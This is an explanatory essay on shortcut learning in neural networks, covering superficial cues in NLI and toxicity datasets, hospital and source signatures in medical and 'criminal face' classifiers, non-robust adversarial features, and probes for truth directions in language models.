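A language model reads 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, writing each as a one-line program, such as a check for whether the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". After removing faulty programs and duplicates, the method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, then ranks them and takes the top ten. For the causal test, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. If the edit reliably lowers the network's probability for the label associated with the pattern, the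 network was using the pattern, or something the edit removed along with it.

| Stage | MultiNLI | Toxic online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns suggested | 625 | 1,695 |
| Distinct working patterns | 172 | 223 |
| Selected for testing | 10 | 10 |
| Passed the causal test on BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Passed the causal test on RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

On MultiNLI, the method again identified word overlap, negation and sentence length. Removing one form of overlap lowered the probability BERT assigned to entailment by 15 points on average, and removing negation words lowered the probability it assigned to contradiction by 8 points.

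The pattern that failed on both networks paired words like "always" in the premise with words like "never" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with its label of all ten, so Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that networks do not use every strong cue. But BERT may well use this pattern too, since they had only 27 usable edits for it and the average drop on BERT was 7 points, almost as large as for negation. The three patterns that passed on BERT and failed on RoBERTa are better evidence that networks do not use every strong cue, since their effects on RoBERTa were less than 3 points.

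The edits are imperfect. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 NLI edits preserved the correct label. Some edits also removed several patterns at once, which could exaggerate the effect of each. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the edited hypothesis contains "cannot", which is missing from the program's list of negation words, so the edit counts as removing negation although the sentence is still negative. Such edits could make a network seem to rely on negation less than it does.

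They also tested words like "superb" and "terrible" in film reviews. None of the 13 patterns passed, which they attribute to these words being part of what the task measures. Redundancy could also explain this result. A review usually still contains plenty of other praise after "superb" is removed, so the network may not depend on that word, just as image classifiers could often work without texture.

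For toxic comments, the patterns that passed the causal test included mentions of race and religion, which are clearly the wrong basis for calling a comment toxic. They also included insults such as "idiot", which had the largest effect and are often what makes a comment toxic. The test can show that a network uses a cue, but a person still has to decide whether the cue is part of the target property.

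The result of nine out of ten suggests that when training data contains a strong superficial cue, a network trained on that data will often use the cue, although RoBERTa's six out of ten shows that this varies between networks. Nine out of ten is not a failure rate, because the language model had looked for patterns that seemed irrelevant to the task and the researchers had chosen in advance to stop at ten. Dividing nine by the 625 candidates would not give a failure rate either, because most of the others never reached the causal test.

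### Cues in tests of newer language models

BERT and RoBERTa are years behind the best models, so the UNMASK results don't show whether a 2026 language model treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Newer datasets still contain similar cues. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing the networks that score a chatbot's responses. They found that in one part, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be the rejected ones, but they did not test whether any network uses this cue.

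Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, tested current models on CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Many of its questions give two probabilities and ask whether an action makes an outcome more likely. Comparing the two numbers nearly always gives the correct answer. A simple classifier using superficial properties of the text reached 87% accuracy, about the same as current language models. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

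A program wrote CLadder's questions, so any shortcuts in them come from the program rather than from annotators. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The small drop has another possible explanation. If a question no longer mentions any hidden common cause, a sensible reader may assume there isn't one and compare the two probabilities, which gives the same answer. A model could do that and still use the causal description when it is present. Testing models on new questions is a better way to check for shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues report that models with high accuracy on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a benchmark with similar questions.

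## The source of an image as the cue: chest X-rays and "criminal" faces

The hypothesis-only classifiers had learned the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. Image classifiers can similarly learn to recognise where a photograph or scan came from, and this lets them score well if most of the positive examples come from one source and most of the negative ones from another.

Let a be the share of the positive examples that come from the first place, and b the share of the negative examples that come from the second. A rule that ranks every image from the first place above every image from the second then scores

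$$\text{AUC} = \frac{a + b}{2}$$

AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both places supply the same mix of positives and negatives, a and b add up to 1 and the rule does no better than guessing. If one place supplies all the positives and the other all the negatives, the rule has an AUC of 1.

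### Pneumonia and the name of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels marked 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans as pneumonia but only 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia scans and the NIH 80% of the others, so the formula gives an AUC of about 0.86 for predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that does this, ignoring the image, and it scored 0.861.

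Their network scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The 0.931 was inflated because the network could use the hospital a scan came from to help rank the patients. That cue does not help within a single hospital, so the network's separate scores, 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans and 0.733 on the NIH's, are a better guide to how well it read the lungs. Given those scores, the Indiana result was about what one should have expected.

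A second network, trained only to identify the hospital, correctly classified 99.95% of the NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per scan were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

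Another network identified, without error, whether each of 6,254 portable scans from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency scans with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41% against 33%), so even a network trained at one hospital could use the department as a cue for pneumonia.

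None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The scores in the second column below come from the formula, and the other scores are the networks'.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
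|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks trained on the four unbalanced sets all did better than the one trained on the balanced set when tested on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and worse on X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score there is imprecise (the 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73). The improvement at the training hospitals is much more certain, and it is hard to explain unless the networks were using the source hospital as a cue.

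Mount Sinai also used a looser standard for pneumonia than the other hospitals. Its labels came from software that marked a scan as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A network that recognised Mount Sinai's scans was therefore partly predicting how the hospital's reports had been turned into labels.

### COVID-19 scans with no overlap between sources

Many of the first systems for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays learned from collections in which a and b were both 1. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt one such collection from 408 scans of COVID-19 patients, taken from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and about 112,000 NIH scans of other patients. A network trained on these did very well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of its predictive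 performance on scans from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish scans also did much worse on the first collection, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the drop could have occurred simply because the disease was harder to see in the Spanish scans. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal, whereas scans that appear in scientific papers probably show the disease unusually clearly. The drop also remained with simpler networks.

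Heat maps of the regions that influenced the network sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited the scans to test whether these cues affected the network's predictions. In one pair of scans, swapping the markers between a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the uninfected patient and divided them by nearly 300 for the infected one. In another scan, moving the shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 scans, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size rarely had so large an effect.

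The scans contained real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a different kind of network to turn healthy-looking scans into COVID-19 scans, and it made the lungs cloudier, which is what radiologists look for. But it also changed the markers, and they conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their classifiers' performance.

They also warn that testing at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. The difference in how patients were positioned, for example, was present in both collections, so a network could use it in either. Zech and colleagues give a more worrying example. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube when they are X-rayed. A network that relies on the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

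Another approach is to search the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* does this with networks that each respond to one suspected cue. Image sharpness and contrast helped to separate the COVID-19 scans from the rest in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, though those three collections could still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for.

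### Beer, beans and knees

In a 2024 study, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the networks' accuracy as moderate.

The target property, drinking beer, is real, and the patients presumably knew whether they drank it. But drinking beer leaves no known mark on a knee, so the image may contain no core feature for the network to find.

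The patients came from several clinical centres. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network could identify the centre that took a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied between centres. If diets varied too, a network could get a modest score from the centre alone. Suppose two centres have 100 patients each, and 60 avoid beans at the first but only 40 at the second. Then a and b are both 0.6, and so is the AUC. A knee X-ray may also contain information about a patient's age, sex or weight, any of which could correlate with drinking beer.

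Blocking the cues one at a time did not work well. According to Dartmouth Health, when the researchers stopped a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored, and a network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

### Hospital signatures in newer medical models

Medical researchers now often adapt a foundation model, a large network already trained on many images, to new tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong et al., 2025) examined ten such models for tissue slides. All ten strongly represented a slide's medical centre, partly because centres stain tissue differently. The models' representations predicted the centre more accurately than they predicted the cancer type. When a classifier built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, slides of other cancers from the same centre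 were typically the cause.

A model's pattern of errors is better evidence of a shortcut than the fact that the hospital can be predicted from its internal activity. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that a model can carry information about a hospital without relying on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) gives an example from brain scans, where a probe can recover the site from a model's internal activity even before pretraining. An untrained network cannot have learned a shortcut, but it passes on some of the information in the image, which the probe can detect.

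Developers can reduce the problem with extra training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that training to reduce the effect of stain and scanner differences made every pathology model tested more consistent across centres, with little loss in the models' ability to tell kinds of tissue apart. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) describes a harder case, in which brain-scan models encoded the content of an image well within each of 17 public collections, but in a way that did not carry over reliably from one collection to another.

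### Photographs of convicts

In 2016 two computer scientists reported that a network could tell criminals from other people by their faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) describes the experiment. It used 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or visible scars. All 730 photographs of "criminals" came from police, 330 from published notices about wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. A program had collected the other 1,126 photographs from the web, so a and b were both 1 again.

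The researchers knew the photographs might differ in superficial ways, so they cropped each one to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale, evened out the brightness and removed traces of image compression. Their best network was then right 89.5% of the time, compared with 61% for labelling everyone innocent. Its AUC was 0.954, higher than the pneumonia network's 0.931.

They also ran two checks. In the first, they labelled the photographs at random, and accuracy fell to 48%. This shows that the network had not simply memorised the faces, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because random labels are unrelated to the source of the photograph as well as to crime. In the second, they added visual noise to hide any signature of the camera, and accuracy fell to 77%. Facial expressions remain visible under such noise, even if it hides the camera's signature.

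*Criminal machine learning*, a case study from the Calling Bullshit course on misleading uses of data, argues that the network was mainly responding to facial expression. Wu and Zhang had reported that the criminals' upper lips were 23% more curved on average, and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was 20% smaller. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth. People usually smile in photographs for a company's website, but they have less reason to smile for an identity card.

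Smiling does not explain a third difference, that the criminals' eyes were 6% closer together. Calling Bullshit also could examine only six of the original photographs and some composite faces. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only more relaxed faces among the non-criminals. This reply does little to rule out a shortcut, because a classifier could use a relaxed expression as easily as a smile.

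Other critics objected that some of the men wore white collars. Wu and Zhang had a better answer to this, because they had cropped out the clothes before training. But they admitted that the collars raised the question of social class, which they had been unable to control for, and they expected accuracy to fall if someone did. They also confirmed that the criminals' photographs were government-issued, while organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of the others for their websites.

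### Telling one collection of faces from another

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) emphasises the source of the images. It mainly discusses a 2020 paper by Hashemi and Hall, which reported 97% accuracy using police mugshots and five ordinary collections of faces. All the mugshots were printed photographs digitised with one model of camera, while all the other images were photographs of live people. The two groups also used different file formats, and only the images of non-criminals were originally in colour. Sex was another, weaker cue. Men made up 4,796 of the 5,000 "criminal" images and 3,727 of the 5,000 others, so a rule that called every man a criminal and every woman a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. Either Hashemi or Hall later told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract their paper.

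Bowyer and colleagues then showed how easy the task was by training a simple classifier on 60% of a set of 1,721 mugshots and 1,721 faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard research collection. It labelled 95.86% of the remaining images correctly. It also classified as criminal 63% of 689 portraits from a third collection, whose subjects had almost certainly never been convicted of anything. The classifier had learned to separate the first two collections, so it had to assign each portrait from the third to one of them.

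This also undermines a calculation that Wu and Zhang offered to calm their critics. They took the rate of crime in China to be 0.36%, and their network flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the others. By Bayes's theorem, a man it flagged would have only a 4.39% chance of being a criminal. The arithmetic is correct, and they were right to include the base rate, but the 7% comes from photographs on websites. If the network flagged 63% of ordinary portraits, as Bowyer and colleagues' classifier did, that chance would be 0.5%, hardly more than the 0.36% for a man picked at random.

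### How the critics knew that the trait was missing

If a network used the source of an image to label a face "criminal", its accuracy is no longer a reason to believe that criminals have a distinctive kind of face. The flaw does not show that no such kind of face exists, because Zech and colleagues found the same flaw in a detector for pneumonia, which is a real disease.

Doctors can diagnose pneumonia from symptoms as well as X-rays, and COVID-19 from laboratory tests (ethics has no agreed equivalent). They could therefore say that the disease was real and that the network had missed it. A court record shows who was convicted, but it doesn't show that convicts share a visible facial trait. Apart from the classifiers, the main support for that idea was Cesare Lombroso's nineteenth-century theory that criminals are born with distinctive features. Later researchers rejected his work because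 it lacked proper control groups.

Bowyer and colleagues also question the label "criminal". They imagine five photographs of one man, taken before he ever thought of crime, after he planned a crime, after he committed it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" means accepting something like Lombroso's theory, while labelling only some of them implies that a plan, an act or a verdict changes a man's face.

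They take this to show that the task has no coherent definition. That seems too strong, since "convicted by the date of the photograph" is a clear label. The thought experiment is better evidence that there is no plausible way for a conviction to show in the picture. Their other example, marijuana, is more damaging to the idea of a natural criminal type. The drug is legal in some American states and not in others, and legislators can make a user a criminal, or reverse that, without changing anyone's face. Criminals are a real group, but other people decide who belongs to it.

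Faces may still carry some information about convictions. A face shows a person's sex, and courts convict far more men than women. Calling Bullshit cites evidence that juries are more likely to convict unattractive defendants. If so, a network might learn which features make a person more likely to be convicted. Bowyer and colleagues mention a study in which people did slightly better than chance at judging photographs from a single source, though its author thought something other than the face was probably responsible. All of these would be cases of mistracking, and none requires a criminal trait to exist.

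People also agree surprisingly often about who looks like a criminal. Wu and Zhang asked 50 students to judge their composite faces, and the students' impressions broadly matched the labels. The psychologist Alexander Todorov has built models that predict such impressions, but Bowyer and colleagues stress that he does not think the impressions are accurate. A network could learn to predict very accurately which faces people will call criminal, even if the faces contained no information about what their owners had done.

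For sceptics who still want an experiment, Bowyer and colleagues propose using identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. Either design would remove most of the difference in the source of the images. If a network could not pick out the criminal in such pairs, that would be good evidence against a visible trait of criminality. Correct picks would be harder to interpret, because prison or poverty might have aged one twin faster than the other.

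High accuracy could not have shown that the trait existed, because the police photographs and the website photographs were different enough to make a high score likely either way. Wu and Zhang wrote that they had expected their classifiers to do badly, and that one could then safely reject the idea of reading character from faces. A low score would indeed have counted against the idea.

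## Predictive pixel patterns that people cannot see

In most of the cases so far, people could eventually name the cue, such as a bird feeder, a metal token or the word "nobody". Networks also use cues that people can't identify, which researchers found by studying adversarial examples, inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. In a well-known example that Buckner describes, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

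*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that such errors arise because ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, so networks learn these patterns too. An attacker can then reverse them without visibly changing the picture. Many researchers had assumed that the errors came from random quirks of the training data.

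### Useful features and robust features

Suppose there are two labels, with y = 1 for "cat" and y = −1 for "dog". Ilyas and colleagues treat a feature f as a rule that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. A feature is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs, so that for some ρ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

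where 𝔼 means the average over all images. A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change δ to every image, so that for some γ above zero

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\Bigr] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ is the set of permitted changes, and "inf" picks out the lowest value that any of them can produce.

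For example, a feature for ear shape might average 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, while a feature for a fine pattern averages 0.4 and −0.4. Both are useful. If the permitted changes can shift the ear feature by only 0.1 but the pattern feature by 1, the worst-case averages for cats are 0.7 for the ear feature and −0.6 for the pattern feature. The ear feature is therefore robust, while the pattern feature is non-robust because an adversary can make it indicate the wrong animal.

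Human perception enters these definitions only through the choice of Δ, which researchers usually limit to changes that people can barely see, if at all. People still recognise the cat after such a change, so they cannot have been relying on a feature that the change reversed.

### Training on photographs that look mislabelled

To show that non-robust features are useful on their own, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

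1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph, such as one of a dog, they chose a target category, such as "cat".
3. They altered the pixels very slightly until the network answered "cat".
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
5. They trained a new network on these relabelled photographs alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

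They chose each target at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, which, for example, made "cat" the target for every dog. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad categories. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
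| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy, but the new network's 43.7% is more impressive than that comparison suggests. A network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call every dog a cat and failed the whole test. The new network had never seen a correctly labelled photograph, yet it often recognised real cats. Unaltered photographs of cats must therefore contain something like the pattern that the researchers had added to the dogs.

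The alterations may have added faint traces of visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh's finding that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. The traces can hardly explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. Eric Wallace objected in 2019 that the second network was merely learning what the first had learned from correct labels. That is true, but very little except the invisible patterns could pass from the first network to the second.

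Separate networks also learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the photographs with fixed targets, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned more from these photographs were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

Some adversarial examples do exploit quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether images altered to fool one network also affected four others that differed only in their random starting values. With the weakest attack, 64% of the images that fooled the first network shifted the other networks' answers by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two categories. With an attack eight times as strong, 0.2% did. Crawford and colleagues also replicated the relabelling experiment and confirmed an earlier finding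 that it fails with images made to fool only one network.

The experiment also works on medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with random targets on five collections. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59% on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where it would give 50%. The experiment does not show where these patterns come from. Some might reflect the disease and others the scanner, in which case a network could be using the hospital as a cue without anyone being able to see it.

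The cues in earlier cases, such as grass, hospital tokens and smiles, were plainly real. These pixel patterns are the strongest candidate so far for something useful but unreal, because they predict the labels of new photographs and separate networks learn them, yet they correspond to nothing people recognise. Still, people have some sense of what networks respond to. Buckner describes a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people adversarial images, many of them apparent nonsense, and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the computer's label more often than chance.

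### Artifacts and interference

Buckner thinks the debate has wrongly assumed that a pattern must be either random noise or a real signal about the category. It could also be an artifact, which carries information but results partly from the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare reveals where a light source is, although there is no glowing disc in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on a visual migraine, which appeared as a jagged shape in Buckner's vision. During that stay, the shape perfectly predicted being in that forest, although it was not a feature of the forest.

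Buckner warns against dismissing a pattern just because people cannot see it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. Whether a pattern counts as an artifact also depends partly on a person's purpose. A film director may add lens flares deliberately, and they are misleading only if a viewer mistakes one for a weapon being fired.

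Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a mechanism that could produce such artifacts. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere slightly with one another. Suppose the "cat" feature overlaps with 40 unrelated features, and raising any one of them by 0.5 raises "cat" by 0.025. An attacker who raises all 40 by 0.5 raises "cat" by 1 without adding anything to the picture that looks like a cat.

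Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made small artificial networks easier to fool, and that training these networks to resist attack reduced superposition. They could test only the second effect in a real image classifier, using an indirect measure. They suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the alterations encode combinations of features that are useful in their own right. If so, each pattern mixes small traces of ordinary features rather than reflecting one hidden property of cats.

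Whether the patterns are real depends on the criteria used. Four possible criteria are that a pattern predicts new data, survives disturbance, is useful for more than one task, and is part of a causal explanation.

### Predicting new data

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a version of the first criterion. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Some groups of cells hold together and travel across the grid, and someone who tracks them can predict much of what happens without calculating every cell. Dennett considers the groups real because tracking them reduces the calculation needed for prediction. McAllister identifies two criteria in Dennett's account, that a real pattern carries over to new cases and that it allows a shorter description of the data.

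The pixel patterns clearly carry over to new cases. Nobody could write down a short description of them, since the only statement of the rule is a network with millions of adjustable values. The same is true of a network that relies on ears and tails, so the lack of a short description is not a reason to treat the invisible patterns differently.

However, Dennett's standard is easy to meet, and a pattern can meet it without being the property the label names. Grass in photographs of cows does, and so do the signs that parents are about to put out presents.

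### Surviving disturbance

Non-robust features fail this criterion by definition if the disturbance is the most damaging change an adversary can find. They do better under some milder changes. Crawford and colleagues cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured their adversarial images, and the network, which had seen similar changes in training, still gave the target label for 95% of them. But 86% of the images made to fool only one network went back to their true label.

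Other changes do much more damage. When Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images corrupted by noise, blur and similar changes, those trained only on non-robust features did little better than guessing, except on pneumonia. An ordinary network for tissue slides, which could use both kinds of feature, scored 89% on clean images and 25% on corrupted ones. A robust network scored 76% and 46%.

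*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of these patterns in 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one.

| Which network was right | Share of photographs |
|---|---|
| Both | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary network | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network | 4.3% |
| Neither | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues think that non-robust cues helped the ordinary network in the second group and misled it in the third. Any two networks will disagree about some photographs, so these shares are only a rough guide. But the ordinary network had misclassified every photograph in the third group, and when the researchers removed fine detail from them, it classified up to 32% correctly. This suggests that fine detail had caused some of the errors.

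The misleading patterns were fragile. Trimming 2% from the edges of every photograph removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the third group and added 873 others. The patterns also depended on the rest of the picture. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail from a misleading photograph into another one, the wrong label transferred only 0.17% of the time. A simple rule such as "this speckle means cat" could not explain such a low rate.

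The fragility of these patterns is a reason not to rely on them, but it is only weak evidence that they are unreal. A faint radio signal is easy to drown out, even though it comes from a real transmitter.

### Usefulness for other tasks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for a stricter standard in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They say that a truly useful feature should help a network under a range of training objectives, and that a pattern useful only for predicting labels is more like a shortcut.

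To test this, they made two new versions of each of two image collections, one using a robust classifier and the other an ordinary one. For each new image, they started from a photograph of something unrelated and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's internal activity resembled its response to a photograph from the intended category. The images made with the robust classifier visibly resembled that category. Those made with the ordinary classifier still looked like the original photographs, so only their non-robust features matched the label.

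Li and colleagues then trained networks on each version with four objectives. One was ordinary label prediction. The other three did not use labels, and required the network to match up altered copies of the same image (contrastive learning), fill in hidden patches (masked image modelling) or remove added noise (diffusion). After training, a probe tried to read the category from the network's internal activity. The researchers compared its accuracy with the result of using ordinary images under the same objective:

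$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the extracted features}}{\text{accuracy after training on ordinary images}}$$

On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.79 under every objective, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, robust features scored 0.88 for label prediction and 0.86 for diffusion, while non-robust features scored 0.65 and 0.14.

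Another experiment ran the test in reverse, starting with patterns extracted from networks that had learned without labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, patterns from a contrastive network gave 60% under contrastive learning, 19% under label prediction, and between 10% and 14% under the other two objectives. This suggests that networks with different objectives learn different invisible patterns, as one would expect if the patterns were artifacts. It also means that agreement between networks is weaker evidence that a pattern is real when they all had the same objective.

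The test may be unfair to faint patterns, though. In the non-robust images, a picture of a dog might contain a barely visible "cat" pattern. A network that has to fill in missing patches will do best by learning about the dog, and it gains little from learning the pattern. The low scores therefore show that these objectives make little use of such patterns, but they don't show that the patterns are unreal. A real property can also have very narrow uses. For example, a banknote's serial number may reveal when the note was printed and be useless for almost everything else.

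Robust and non-robust features are also hard to separate. Crawford and colleagues trained a network on images designed to contain only robust features, but its accuracy under attack was 2%, compared with 62% for a network trained directly to resist attacks. They found that the network still relied on non-robust features, and concluded that robust features can contain non-robust ones. If so, it is hard to call one kind real and the other unreal.

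### A place in causal explanation

Buckner also considers an old philosophical principle, often paraphrased as "to be is to have causal power". By this test, the migraine shape is not a real feature of the forest, because medicine that removed it would leave the trees unchanged. Buckner contrasts the shape with complex patterns that a network might use to predict how a protein folds. If scientists could use those patterns to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the patterns were more than artifacts.

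Altering the pixel patterns changes a network's answer, so they have a causal effect on the network. Whether altering them changes the animal is a poor test, because ears are a good sign of a cat and painting over them in a photograph does not change the animal either. A fairer test is whether something about cats causes the patterns to appear in photographs of them. The patterns predict the label on new photographs, so something must connect them to cats, but it could be the animal's coat, its usual surroundings or the way people photograph it. The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, so whether the patterns pass this test remains open.

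This is also the criterion at issue between Harman and Sturgeon, and a moral feature could meet the other three without settling their dispute.

### What the ImageNet counts leave out

Cats and dogs exist, so none of these patterns has a missing target. A pattern caused by a cat's coat might count as a core feature, and one caused by the usual surroundings of cats would be spurious. A pattern that is only a jumble of traces, like "grue", might be too contrived to count as a natural property. Nobody can yet sort the patterns into these groups, because people can't see what they are.

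The 12.6% and 3.2% counts of spurious features across ImageNet both come from robust networks. Their training discourages the use of non-robust features, so the counts largely leave out the features that people would find hardest to judge. In an ordinary network, the share of predictive features that fail to track their target property could be higher or lower, depending on what the non-robust features turn out to be.

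## Truth, fiction and morality inside language models

Research on language models usually starts with a named concept, such as truth or harm, whereas the research on pixel patterns dealt with predictive features that nobody could name. Researchers look for activity inside the model that rises and falls with the concept. They usually use a probe, which is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

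### How a probe reads a concept

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list.

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements they can check, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each one through the model, record the list for the last token at some layer, and train a classifier to separate the lists for true statements from those for false ones. The model itself stays as it was. The most common kind of probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

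$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

In this formula, h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of all possible lists, and a statement's position along that direction is a feature in the sense used so far. This is why researchers use the terms "truth direction" and "moral direction".

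A probe with 97% accuracy has found something that goes with the label in those statements, which could be truth or could be the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is the score of a classifier that sees only simple properties of the input, such as its words or letters. If a perfect score is 1, the useful figure is how much of the remaining gap the probe closes:

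$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

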